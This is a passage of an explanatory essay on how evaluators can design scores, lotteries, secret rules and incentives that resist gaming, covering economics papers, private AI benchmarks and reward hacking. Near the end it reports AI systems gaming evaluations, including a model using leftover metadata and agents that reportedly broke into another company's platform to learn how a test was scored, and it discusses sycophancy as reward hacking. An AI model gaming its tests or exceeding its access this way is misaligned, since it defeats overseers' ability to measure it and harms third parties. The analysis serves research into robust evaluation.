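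The restriction to linear rules also matters, because nonlinear rules can typically do better. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge this, but defend linear rules as simpler and easier to verify and commit to. In *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019), Ball constructs a nonlinear rule that beats every linear one when gaming ability varies enough. It recognises only two scores, one low and one high, and severely punishes any other. People choose between the two, and their choice gives information about their quality. Ball doesn't consider the rule realistic, because people would have to control their scores perfectly, the evaluator would have to measure those scores without error, and nobody could opt out. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) offers another alternative to a single linear rule, in which what people report about themselves determines which decision rule applies to them and which score they should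 submit.

The advice reverses when the college cares enough about gaming ability. A pupil who is good at preparing for tests may also do well in later courses, so a college might value both traits. A higher weight makes the score less informative about the natural action η but more informative about gaming ability γ. Suppose the college wants to match a blend of the two, with a share κ on gaming ability and the rest on the natural action. For uncorrelated traits and m = 1, the turning point under Frankel and Kartik's formula is κ = 0.38. Below that, the college should commit to a weight lower than the fixed point, and above it to a higher one. At m = 10 the turning point is 0.73, so the college should hold back over a wider range of κ when scores are easier to manipulate.

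### Why competing evaluators drift to the fixed point

So far the evaluator has been large enough for people to respond to its rule in particular, as websites respond to Google's. But applicants to a single bank or college among many prepare for the market as a whole, so if one college discounts test scores, they will study to the test as much as before. That college bears the full loss from misallocation but sees almost no reduction in gaming.

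In the worked case, suppose all colleges use the committed weight of 0.590 and each loses 0.289. A small college that switches to 0.742 cuts its loss to 0.258, since its switch hardly affects how applicants behave. Every other college has the same reason to switch. As they do, gaming increases, and the market ends up at a weight of 0.682, with each college losing 0.318. Frankel and Kartik use this fixed point to predict what a competitive market will do, and suggest that government intervention or collusion could improve on it. They infer that a more competitive college sector would admit students less accurately. This is plausible but unproved, because they don't model the number of colleges.

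### Committing to a score but leaving the decision open

Most lenders in the United States rely on credit scores from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO) rather than building their own. FICO combines features such as the length of a borrower's credit history and the share of available credit in use. Borrowers can lower that share by spreading their spending over several cards, without becoming less likely to default. Ball asks how much a scorer like FICO can achieve if it can commit to a formula but the lender can respond to the score however it likes.

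If there is only one feature, a scorer limited to linear formulas gains nothing by muting its score, because the lender will scale it back up. With several features, the scorer can put less weight on some and more on others so that the score is still right on average, and the lender has no reason to adjust it. The lender knows that the weights are distorted but can't correct them because it doesn't see the separate features. An evaluator who sees the work itself, such as a human rater, doesn't have this protection against undoing the distortion.

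In Ball's running example, two features indicate quality equally well, but the ability to game the second varies twice as much as the ability to game the first. Solving his equations with the variance of quality set to 1 gives the following weights and average squared errors.

| Arrangement | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody games | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.3333 |
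| Lender sees both features, no commitment | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.3770 |
| Scorer commits to the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.3765 |
| Lender commits to the decision | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.3747 |

If the lender could see the features behind the committed score, it would want weights of about 0.335 and 0.289. The scorer therefore overweights the first feature and underweights the second, where gaming does more damage. The scorer also underweights a feature more if it would be very informative without gaming, because it would otherwise get a high weight and attract more gaming.

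The errors fall in the order Ball's theorems predict, but the differences are tiny. Gaming adds about 0.044 to the error, and even full commitment by the lender removes only 0.002 of that. The scorer removes about a quarter as much as the lender could. If the two features were equally easy to game, the scorer couldn't improve on showing the lender everything. Ball leaves open whether competing scorers could sustain any of the gain. He cites some evidence from a field experiment in Kenya, in which a rule based on a similar model beat one trained without regard to manipulation, though the latter is easier to beat than the fixed point.

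*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) studies the reverse division of powers, in which an evaluator inherits a score from someone else, such as a public benchmark or an already-trained reward model, and can choose only the decision that follows from it. The score alone would reward truthful reports, but the person reporting also cares about the decision, which gives them a reason to shade the report.

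### When the evaluator should lower the bar

When the verdict is yes or no, an evaluator uses less than it knows by setting a standard of proof other than the one that best fits the evidence. In the earlier cut-off example, the evaluator prevented gaming by raising the standard. *Testing under information manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2023) shows that when test results are partly random, lowering the standard is sometimes better.

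They describe a manager deciding whether to hire a candidate, such as a pilot who has taken a psychological test. The manager wants to hire fit candidates and reject unfit ones, but either kind can put effort into preparing for the test. Preparation improves the likely result without changing fitness. Suppose at first that only unfit candidates prepare. If the standard is very low, they will probably pass anyway, so preparing isn't worth the effort. If it is very high, they will probably fail even if they prepare. They prepare most when the standard is somewhere in between, so the manager can discourage them by raising or lowering it from that point.

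The direction depends on what the manager believed before the test. When most candidates are fit, the standard is already low, and the manager should commit to one that is lower still. When most are unfit, the standard is high and should go higher. In one of Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's examples, results run from 0 to 1 and unfit candidates prepare most when the standard is 0.5. Their formulas, with fit candidates' readiness set at two-thirds on a scale from 0 to 1, give these standards:

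| Share of candidates who are unfit | Standard without commitment | Committed standard | Standard the manager would prefer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 55% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

In both rows, the committed manager leans towards the decision it would have made without a test. Frankel and Kartik's evaluator does something similar when it lowers β, which moves the awards closer to the average. But their result comes from unequal gaming ability, while the manager's comes from how the payoff to preparation rises and then falls with the standard.

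The effect on accuracy is again small. In the first row, commitment reduces wrong decisions by about a tenth of a percentage point, from roughly 42 per cent. It also makes every candidate better off, since a lower bar is easier to pass and unfit candidates spend less on preparing for it. In the second row, the manager gains by setting a higher bar, which makes the candidates worse off.

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun suggest that lower standards for promising cases fit the record of the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency has approved some drugs it had designated "breakthrough" therapies, only for later trials to find that they had limited efficacy. This is weak support, because a regulator might also relax its standards just to get a promising drug to patients sooner.

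The advice reverses if the candidates who prepare are mainly the qualified ones. Qualified doctoral students, for instance, can raise their exam results a lot by studying, while unqualified ones may gain little. Preparation then helps the examiner tell them apart, so the examiner should move the standard towards the point that encourages the most effort, raising it when most candidates are qualified and lowering it when most are not. An examiner who misjudges which group is responding to the standard will move it the wrong way.

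The manager can do better still by asking candidates before the test whether they are fit. Those who say they are fit take the test, and those who say they are unfit skip it and get a fixed chance of being hired. That chance is just large enough to make admitting unfitness as attractive as preparing for the test and claiming to be fit, so unfit candidates no longer prepare. This arrangement depends on commitment even more than a fixed standard does, because the manager must sometimes hire someone who has just admitted to being unfit.

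## Does keeping the rule secret or random work better?

The evaluators described so far announced a rule and kept to it. Many real evaluators prefer to leave people uncertain about the rule, and they can do so in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose an examiner has time to mark only three of the ten topics on a syllabus. She could fix three in advance and keep them secret. She could announce that she will draw three at random on the morning of the exam. Or she could decide which topics count after reading the scripts.

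All three methods leave pupils unsure what to revise, but only the announced random draw is a full commitment, because pupils know the odds and can in principle check that the examiner kept to them. The locked list is also fixed in advance, but it works only while it stays secret, and an examiner who decides afterwards hasn't committed to anything.

### A lottery over verdicts

In the inspection game, the evaluator randomized whether to check. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, study randomizing the verdict itself. In their simplest example, half the applicants are undeserving and have feature 1, and the other half are deserving and have feature 2. Applicants gain 1 from being accepted and lose 0.5 by faking feature 2. If the evaluator accepts only feature 2, every undeserving applicant fakes it, so the evaluator accepts everyone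 and is right half the time. The evaluator can't fix this by requiring a higher feature, because 2 is the maximum. Braverman and Garg compare this to judging people by the number of books in their study when the room can hold no more.

If the evaluator always accepts feature 2 and accepts feature 1 with probability 0.5, faking raises an applicant's chances by 0.5. That gain equals the cost of faking, so nobody benefits from it. The evaluator judges all the deserving and half the undeserving correctly, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. Raising the probability to 0.51 would make faking a net loss and lower accuracy by only half a percentage point.

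This lottery is 25 points more accurate than the fixed-point rule and 25 points less accurate than the best rule in a world without gaming. Since nobody has faked anything, everyone with feature 1 is undeserving, and the evaluator could gain 25 points, reaching 100 per cent, by switching to the after-the-fact best rule and rejecting them all. Breaking the commitment removed about a tenth of the error in Frankel and Kartik's worked case, but here it removes all of it. Braverman and Garg prove that whenever a lottery beats the best deterministic rule, the evaluator has some incentive to break the commitment, so an evaluator who cannot commit gains nothing from randomness.

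A lottery can be worthwhile even when a fixed bar makes no mistakes. Suppose there are 100 applicants, one at each score from 1 to 100. Those with 50 or more are deserving, and each extra point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A bar at 52 sorts everyone correctly, but the applicants at 50 and 51 must raise their scores to reach it. Braverman and Garg define efficiency as accuracy minus what deserving people spend on changing their features. They prove that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, there is a most efficient rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features. In this example, the chance of acceptance could be a third at 49, two-thirds at 50 and certain from 51. This lottery misjudges two-thirds of an applicant on average, but saves the deserving a total expense equal to the value of one acceptance.

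The law may forbid such lotteries by requiring identical outcomes for identical applicants. When many evaluators share a market, each also has little reason to keep its lottery, for the same reason that competing colleges drift to the fixed point.

Braverman and Garg's alternative is to make the evidence noisier. In the two-feature example, suppose a noisy test reports half of the undeserving as having feature 2, and the evaluator accepts everyone with that result. Faking again raises an applicant's chances by only 0.5, and accuracy is again 75 per cent. But now two-thirds of those with a result of 2 are deserving, so accepting them all is also the best rule after the fact. Restricting what an evaluator can see may therefore be easier to sustain than a promise to ignore information, because the evaluator has no sharper information to be tempted by.

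### When a lottery beats the best fixed rule

*Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025, revised 2026) extends the argument to any number of features. In its model, the evaluator publishes a mixture of rules and draws a new one at random for each person. The best mixture is never worse than the best single rule, because a single rule is a mixture that gives that rule all the probability.

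Whether randomizing is strictly better depends on whom it discourages. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin between two rules that are vulnerable to different tricks. Someone able to game either rule, but not both, gets in half the time instead of always. If a half-chance of acceptance isn't worth the effort of gaming either rule, that person gives up. Someone whom one rule already accepts may also decide that gaming the other isn't worth the extra half-chance. These effects apply to deserving people too, so randomizing helps only if most of the gaming it prevents is by undeserving people.

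Geary and Gouk tested this with simulated gaming on data about houses, consumer credit and card fraud. They compared a coin toss between two decision trees with the best single tree from the same pool, chosen with gaming in mind. As they varied the difficulty of gaming, the mixture's largest gains in accuracy were 15 points on houses, 8 on credit and 13 on card fraud. When gaming was prohibitively hard, or so easy that everyone could do it, the mixture had no advantage, and at one difficulty level on the credit data it did slightly worse. Using more than two trees added little. Geary and Gouk tried only 2,000 random pairs on each dataset, so better mixtures may exist, but the researchers have no efficient way to find them.

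### Paying by coin toss

Randomness has a different effect when people dislike risk. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier, and an employer who wants both done. If the employer publishes pay formulas that are linear in measured performance, some workers will always put all their effort into the easier task, even if they can choose from a menu of formulas. The employer can counter this by tossing a coin to decide which task earns the higher rate. Neglecting one task is then a gamble, so a risk-averse worker evens out the effort as insurance.

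The employer has to compensate the worker for the remaining risk, so the lottery isn't always worthwhile. Ederer and colleagues prove that it beats every menu of published linear formulas in several limiting cases, if the employer values balanced effort enough. These include cases where workers only slightly prefer one task, and cases where workers are very averse to risk and the employer measures performance precisely. The lottery loses if the employer already knows which task is easier, or if workers are too tolerant of risk to spread their effort. That last condition matters for AI because standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward and ignores how much it varies. Braverman and Garg's lottery doesn't depend on risk aversion.

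Ederer and colleagues also concede that a sufficiently complicated published formula could do better than a coin toss between two linear formulas. They argue for the coin toss on the grounds that it is much easier to describe and understand.

The employer could also wait until the results are in and then choose the cheaper formula, which is the one that pays the lower rate for whichever task the worker did more of. This penalises lopsided work more reliably than a coin toss does, so workers balance their effort better and bear less risk. Ederer and colleagues find that the employer does at least as well this way as with the coin toss.

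Discretion helps here because the employer's selfish choice hurts the workers it wants to deter. It would ruin Braverman and Garg's scheme because their evaluator would be tempted to trust features that applicants had stopped faking, and applicants who foresaw this would have a reason to fake them again. Even with discretion, the employer is partly committed, since it must use one of two formulas that it wrote down in advance.

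### Hiding a fixed rule

Geary and Gouk also tested secrecy. Their simulated applicants knew which trees the evaluator might be using but not which one it had chosen, and they shared the outcomes of past decisions, with 5 per cent of the reports wrong. On the card-fraud data, a hidden tree was at first at least as accurate as the published mixture. Within 100 reports, the applicants had largely identified the tree, and its accuracy had fallen below the mixture's. On the other two datasets, secrecy gave a larger advantage at first, but a fully identified tree was again less accurate than the mixture. Even applicants who know everything about the mixture can't tell which tree it will pick. Secrecy is therefore most useful for a rule that the evaluator will apply only a few times, to people who don't share their outcomes.

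Hiding the rule can backfire even if the rule never leaks. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers people who cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, as when universities publish past admission cut-offs. These people respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

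Suppose deserving applicants can obtain either of two certificates, and a school that has long accepted certificate A discovers that it should accept B instead. If the school announces the change, applicants switch at once. Otherwise, they keep applying with A and being rejected until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memory, which takes 7 rounds for γ = 0.9 and 69 rounds for γ = 0.99.

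Secrecy also makes it harder for the evaluator to learn. Under a published rule, applicants who have no way of getting in usually stay as they are, so the evaluator sees their real features. Under a hidden rule, they may switch to features that used to work, which hides their original ones. Shao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, applicants' responses to past rules multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ). Not knowing applicants' original features can multiply it by the number of different starting points from which people can reach the same features.

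These are worst cases for an evaluator that doesn't randomise, in a setting where some rule would classify everyone correctly after people responded to it. They show that secrecy can hurt deserving people, who may also need to know the rule to meet it, but they don't show that secrecy usually does harm.

### Private benchmarks for AI

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues apply hidden and random rules to benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which developers compare AI models. They are concerned that a developer that trains for the tested tasks may neglect everything else, even though the improvement on those tasks is real.

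Society cares about many tasks, each weighted by how much it matters. The evaluator knows only some of them. The developer may know others, since large developers build their own private tests, and some tasks may be unknown to both. The evaluator first publishes how it will select tasks and score a model. The developer then trains its model, and the evaluator selects the tasks and posts the score. The developer wants a high score, while the evaluator wants the model to do well on everything society cares about, including tasks the evaluator doesn't know about.

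A published, fixed set of tasks that leaves anything out can't guarantee that the developer will build the model society prefers. For any model that scores below the best on the published tasks, there could be a missing task at which it excels, and which matters enough to outweigh all the published ones. Society would then prefer that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it. This proves only that every incomplete set fails in some possible world. In ours, an incomplete set may still work well, because training on the published tasks may also improve performance on the missing ones.

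Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep its list of tasks private, draw one task from it at random after the developer has submitted the model, and use performance on that task as the whole score. The developer then does best by maximising its average performance over all the tasks it thinks might be on the list, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. They prove that society's loss, compared with the best possible model, is at most

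4B × TV(μ, π).

Here μ is the set of weights that reflect what society cares about, and π is the developer's belief about what the evaluator might test. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of weight that would have to move to turn π into μ. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, ten tasks matter equally, and the developer is sure that one of them won't be tested but thinks the other nine are equally likely. TV is then 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4. If TV is 0.25 or more, the bound is at least 1 and rules nothing out.

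The developer broadens its effort here more because the list is secret than because tasks are drawn from it at random. If the developer knew the list, it would maximise its average score over the list, just as it would if the evaluator published the list and scored every task on it. The random draw mainly reveals the list slowly. The scheme works best when the developer overestimates how much the evaluator might test. Society gets the ideal model if the developer knows everything that matters and wrongly believes the evaluator might test all of it.

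### Noisy scores or leaked tasks

A score based on one task is a poor measurement. If the evaluator draws k tasks from a private list of N, the variance of the average score is σ²/k × (N − k)/(N − 1), where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across the list. Drawing more tasks reduces this variance but shows the developer more of the list.

Truong and colleagues model a developer whose beliefs initially match what society cares about and who updates them as it sees which tasks come up. After t rounds, the developer has seen kt tasks. In a universe of M tasks, it then gives a weight of kt/(kt + M) to the pattern it has observed and the rest to its original beliefs. The bound on society's loss is 4B times the weight on the observed pattern, so the bound grows with every round. The table shows the formulas' results for a universe of 400 tasks, a private list of 90 and a σ of 0.3.

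| Tasks drawn per round | Standard deviation of the score | Weight on observed tasks after 10 rounds | Weight after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 2% | 33% |
| 9 | 0.10 | 18% | 82% |
| 36 | 0.04 | 47% | 95% |

With one task per round, the developer learns little, but the score is too noisy to rank models that differ by a few points. With 36 tasks, the score is fairly precise, but after ten rounds nearly half of the developer's belief comes from what the evaluator has revealed. The noise makes the score less accurate than it would be under the best after-the-fact rule, because once the model is submitted the evaluator could score it on all 90 tasks. The evaluator could even do this and publish only the average, but Truong and colleagues' model excludes that option by assuming that the developer sees the tasks used. Outsiders could not then check the score, and Truong and colleagues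 already list reduced auditability as a drawback of private benchmarks.

The evaluator can offset the leakage by improving its list of tasks. It finds missing tasks through reports of failures in use and audits of coverage, and shifts a share ρ of its testing towards them each round. The developer's earlier knowledge of the tests then goes out of date, and what it learns from the new ones is closer to what society cares about. The loss can therefore rise at first and fall later, although some may remain if the corrections are imprecise.

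To test these predictions, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills and used the model to build a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew of only four of the skills, which left it with 90 of the tasks. A simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

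In a single round, publishing more of the 90 tasks couldn't make the developer train for the four missing skills. When the tasks were drawn privately, a developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough tasks to practise on came close to the best possible result for society. A developer that knew of fewer skills did worse, because it couldn't prepare for tasks it had never thought of.

The researchers then ran 200 rounds, varying the number of tasks per round from 1 to 64 and the correction rate from 0 to 0.2. Society's total loss ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7. It was highest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and corrected its list slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks operate by default. HELM, a well-known evaluation suite, gained only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

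Truong and colleagues also derive a formula for the number of tasks to draw, but it was only a rough guide in the simulations. In one case it gave about 10 tasks when 3 worked best. In another it gave about 12 when 34 worked best, though a wide range of numbers did almost as well. The simulations used MMLU-Pro only as a realistic pool of tasks. The whole scheme depends on what developers believe about the hidden list, and how real developers form those beliefs remains untested.

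### When the evaluated party looks for the rule

Braverman and Garg reject secrecy as a practical solution because some information is bound to leak over time. AI systems may speed this up by searching for the scoring rule. The OpenAI model that answered 4 when asked for an odd number had found its clue in leftover metadata. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into another company's platform during a security test, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored. A hidden list of tasks may stay secret from such systems only as long as its security holds. Once the list leaks, the developer's incentives are as narrow as if the evaluator had published it.

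Less has to be kept secret with a published lottery, since knowing the odds doesn't help anyone beat them. But the draw must stay secret and unpredictable until the work is submitted. A system that could read or predict the random numbers would know which rule it faced and could game that one. People also have to believe that the evaluator draws as announced, which Geary and Gouk say may require audits or publicly verifiable randomness.

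Repeated attempts weaken a lottery too. In the two-feature example, an undeserving applicant who can reapply for a fresh draw has a 94 per cent chance of getting in within four tries without faking anything. An evaluator who allows resubmission therefore needs to reuse each applicant's first draw.

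## When does a rule reward real improvement instead of faking?

In Hardt and colleagues' game, every change people make to their features is gaming, so the evaluator can only limit the damage. When people can also improve, a rule that they couldn't influence would prevent faking but give them no reason to improve.

### Strong rewards for part of the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

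Suppose a school can measure the teaching of basic skills exactly but can't measure the teaching of higher-order thinking at all. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for each unit of basic teaching is then

B₁ − sB₂.

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more basic teaching, B₂ is the value of a little more higher-order teaching, and s is how much higher-order teaching a teacher drops for each extra unit of basic teaching. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. If B₁ = 1 and s = 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5 when B₂ = 1 and zero when B₂ = 2. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, s is negative and the bonus should exceed B₁. For example, the best bonus is 1.5 when B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1 and s = −0.5.

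Frankel and Kartik's evaluator also weakens its rewards, but to keep a signal informative. Here a strong reward does harm even if the signal is perfectly accurate, because of what the signal leaves out.

In an extreme case, the best bonus is always zero. A homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the contractor neglects those entirely. The contractor minds how much total attention the job takes, but not how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all of the contractor's attention to punctuality, so a fixed fee works best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This result assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the contractor worked only when paid for results, a fixed fee would produce nothing.

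An employer can also separate the tasks, giving the easily measured ones to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence for their theory. Franchisees keep at least 90 per cent of their extra sales, while managers of very similar company-owned stores typically get no explicit incentive pay. A manager on commission might neglect the store's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the company. The pattern fits the theory, but the model came after the observation, and other differences between owners and employees could also explain it.

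### Weighting features so that honest effort pays

Useful effort sometimes affects several observable features at once, which gives the evaluator more evidence. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) model a person who divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The activities raise a set of features at different rates, and the evaluator sees only the features.

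Suppose a student's grade depends only on a test. An hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour spent on cheating adds 3, so the student cheats. Changing how much the test counts doesn't help, because it scales both gains equally. Now suppose the teacher also grades homework. The same hour of studying adds 2 points to the homework score too, while cheating on the test adds nothing to it. Once homework counts for more than a third of the grade, an hour of studying raises the grade more than an hour of cheating does.

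Students can fake homework too. If an hour of copying answers adds 3 points to the homework mark, the teacher can't give homework too much weight either. The table shows how much an hour of each activity adds to the final grade.

| Weight on test / homework | Studying | Cheating on the test | Copying homework | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | Cheat |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | Cheat |
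| 0.5 / 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Study |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | Copy |

Studying is the best response when the test's weight is between one-third and two-thirds, because it raises both marks, even though there are faster ways to raise each one alone.

Whether suitable weights exist depends on how quickly the student could get the same marks without studying. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark. Matching that would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, which is 20 minutes longer than studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, faking the same marks would take only 48 minutes, and no weights could make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can induce an activity if and only if no mix of other activities produces features at least as good with less effort.

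They also prove that if any rule that rewards better features can induce the effort the evaluator wants, a weighted sum of the features can too. If the student can get equally good features in less time by faking, no such rule works, however complicated. Otherwise, the duality theorem of linear programming guarantees a set of weights at which no activity raises the score more per hour than the desired one. The right weights depend on how many hours the student has and how quickly returns diminish, but their existence depends on neither.

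Ball's nonlinear rules, by contrast, beat every linear one. He wants to measure the quality of people who differ in how well they game, while Kleinberg and Raghavan want to direct the effort of one person whose options the evaluator knows. Even Kleinberg and Raghavan's rules can fail when students differ. Suppose one student earns 4 points an hour by cheating and 3 by copying, and another earns 3 by cheating and 4.5 by copying. The first studies only if the test's weight is between 0.33 and 0.5, and the second only if it is between 0.56 and 0.67, so the teacher could get either to study, but not both with the same weights.

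### Correlations don't show what people will improve

Kleinberg and Raghavan's teacher knows what effect studying has, but an evaluator who has only records of past applicants often doesn't know the effects of what applicants do. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, imagine a software company that considers applicants' contributions to open-source projects. Contributing might build skill, or people who are already skilled might be more likely to contribute.

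Suppose half of past applicants contributed, and 80 per cent of contributors were skilled, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The company starts rewarding contributions, and everyone contributes. If contributing builds skill, 80 per cent of applicants will be skilled. If skill leads to contributing, the share of skilled applicants stays at 50 per cent, and contributions no longer help the company identify them. The old records are the same in both cases, so the company cannot predict the outcome from those two variables alone.

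Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as the average change in true quality that results from people's responses to it. They imagine a procedure that takes any data, and any description of how hard the features are to change, and either returns a rule that brings improvement or reports that none exists. Someone who knew which variables had a direct causal link, but not the direction of each link, could use this procedure to find the directions. For a link between V and W, they would treat W as the quality to improve, specify that everything except V is too hard to change, and run the procedure. It would find a rule only if V affects W. Passively observed data don't generally reveal the direction of cause and effect, so the procedure would need causal knowledge from another source.

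The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average. This assumption fails if, for example, a change helps some people exactly as much as it harms others. The theorem also concerns a procedure that works for any set of costs, so a particular company could still find a good rule through luck or experience. Miller and colleagues say that their results are "not hardness results per se", because an evaluator can acquire causal knowledge. For instance, it can announce the rule to a randomly chosen group and compare their later quality with everyone else's, but it then needs a measure of quality that the rule doesn't reward. Intuition is a poor substitute for such a trial. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality did not make employees more productive, although it sounds as if it should.

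Rewarding a feature that doesn't cause quality can still lead to real improvement, so a rule that ignores all such features may remove a useful incentive. For example, a test score doesn't make anyone skilled, but rewarding it can lead people to practise. In one of Miller and colleagues' examples, the rule uses only a non-causal feature, and true quality rises whenever raising the feature together with its underlying cause takes less effort than raising the feature alone. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) notes that an evaluator may not want people to change a feature even when changing it affects the outcome, so causal features aren't always good ones to reward.

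### Where to set the bar when some of the effort is real

In the earlier example, where applicants above 0.5 deserve acceptance, a cut-off of 0.7 made no errors because it allowed for everyone faking an extra 0.2. If raising the score raises quality by the same amount, cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 both make no errors, but fewer applicants improve enough to deserve acceptance under the higher one. With a cut-off of 0.5, everyone who starts above 0.3 ends up deserving acceptance, which is 70 per cent of applicants, compared with 50 per cent under a cut-off of 0.7.

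Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, study cases where better features make a person more likely to deserve acceptance but don't guarantee it. With a single feature, they prove that the most accurate threshold is at least as high as the one that would be best if nobody reacted to the rule, and no higher than the gaming-proof one. They don't need a causal diagram because they assume that people who change their features become as likely to deserve acceptance as people who already had those features. In the software example, this holds if contributing builds skill, but not if it only reflects skill. They therefore assume the causal fact that Miller and colleagues say an evaluator has to find out.

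If the evaluator does know which features cause the outcome, it can sometimes eliminate its errors by getting people to improve. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider a lender who sees income, which affects whether people repay, and education, which is correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. Suppose everyone with an income above 60 repays, nobody below 40 does, and background decides the cases in between. A lender who requires 60 and ignores education makes no errors, provided that everyone between 40 and 60 is willing to raise their income to 60, which makes them reliable borrowers. If the lender also counted education, some would get another qualification instead and be no more likely to repay.

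When some people can't make the move, the lender rejects a few who would have repaid. Education might have helped to identify them, so ignoring it reduces accuracy. The lender may also prefer to allow some faking. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the firm wants unqualified people to improve but lets qualified people with poor features gain acceptance by faking, since it benefits from accepting them.

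### Does finite evaluation make reward hacking inevitable?

AI developers face Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem when a reward model leaves out part of what they want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield described the reward model as an incomplete contract in 2019, according to *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026). Wang and Huang claim to prove in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) that any optimised AI will neglect the qualities its evaluation doesn't cover, whatever the training method.

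Their first four axioms are that output has several dimensions of quality, that the evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does, that the AI responds to the evaluation, and that its effort is limited. In the model built on these, the AI divides its effort among the qualities, with diminishing returns on each. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives its behaviour, with the developer's true goals driving the rest. If a quality has a true weight of w and the evaluation gives it a weight of r, its distortion index is

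D = λr/w + (1 − λ).

For a quality that the evaluation omits, r is zero and D is 1 − λ. This remainder corresponds to the contractor's willingness to work without a bonus.

The table applies the formula to three equally important qualities, with λ = 0.5 and the output on each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, each quality gets a third of the effort.

| Quality | r/w | D | Share of effort |
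|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasing the user | 2.2 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Factual accuracy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 30% |
| A quality the evaluation omits | 0 | 0.5 | 6% |

Wang and Huang explain sycophancy as overinvestment in pleasing users because raters reward it too much. They also state that every quality the evaluation overweights (D above 1) gets more effort than it should. Accuracy is a counterexample here. The evaluation overweights accuracy but overweights pleasing the user even more, so accuracy gets less than a third of the effort.

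The ranking is the most useful part for a developer. It depends only on r/w, so the developer can calculate it before deployment from the reward model's sensitivity to each quality and an estimate of each quality's importance. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, includes a version of the index, but it has users label which qualities each test covers instead of calculating r from the reward model.

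The axioms alone don't establish inevitability. The second axiom allows any evaluation with fewer dimensions than quality has, including a single score equal to the weighted sum of everything the developer wants. An AI that maximised this score would divide its effort perfectly. The proof excludes this case by assuming that some qualities have no effect on the reward. That is often true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the score having fewer dimensions. Truong and colleagues make the weaker claim that an incomplete task list can fail.

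Wang and Huang also assume that each quality takes its own separate effort. They concede that distortion shrinks when effort on one quality improves another, but argue that some remains. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, distortion can disappear entirely. The teacher never observes learning, yet the right weights lead the student to spend all their effort studying. Without these extra assumptions, the remaining claim is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's original point. An AI that responds to its score will put too little effort into a quality that neither affects the score nor benefits from anything else the AI does to raise it.

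A fifth axiom is that each tool adds at least one new quality to check, and a fixed share of all pairs of tools add another, such as whether the AI passes the output of one correctly to the next. The number of qualities then grows with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs add a quality and the developer can check three qualities per tool, coverage is at most 92 per cent with 10 tools, 12 per cent with 100 and about 1 per cent with 1,000.

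Given the axiom, this conclusion holds for any evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang defend the axiom by arguing that a multi-tool system would be pointless if its tools never interacted. But if each tool interacts with only five others, the number of qualities grows in proportion to the number of tools, and the same developer could keep checking about 86 per cent of the qualities. Counting qualities may also understate how well the important ones are covered, since a sensible developer checks the most important interactions first.

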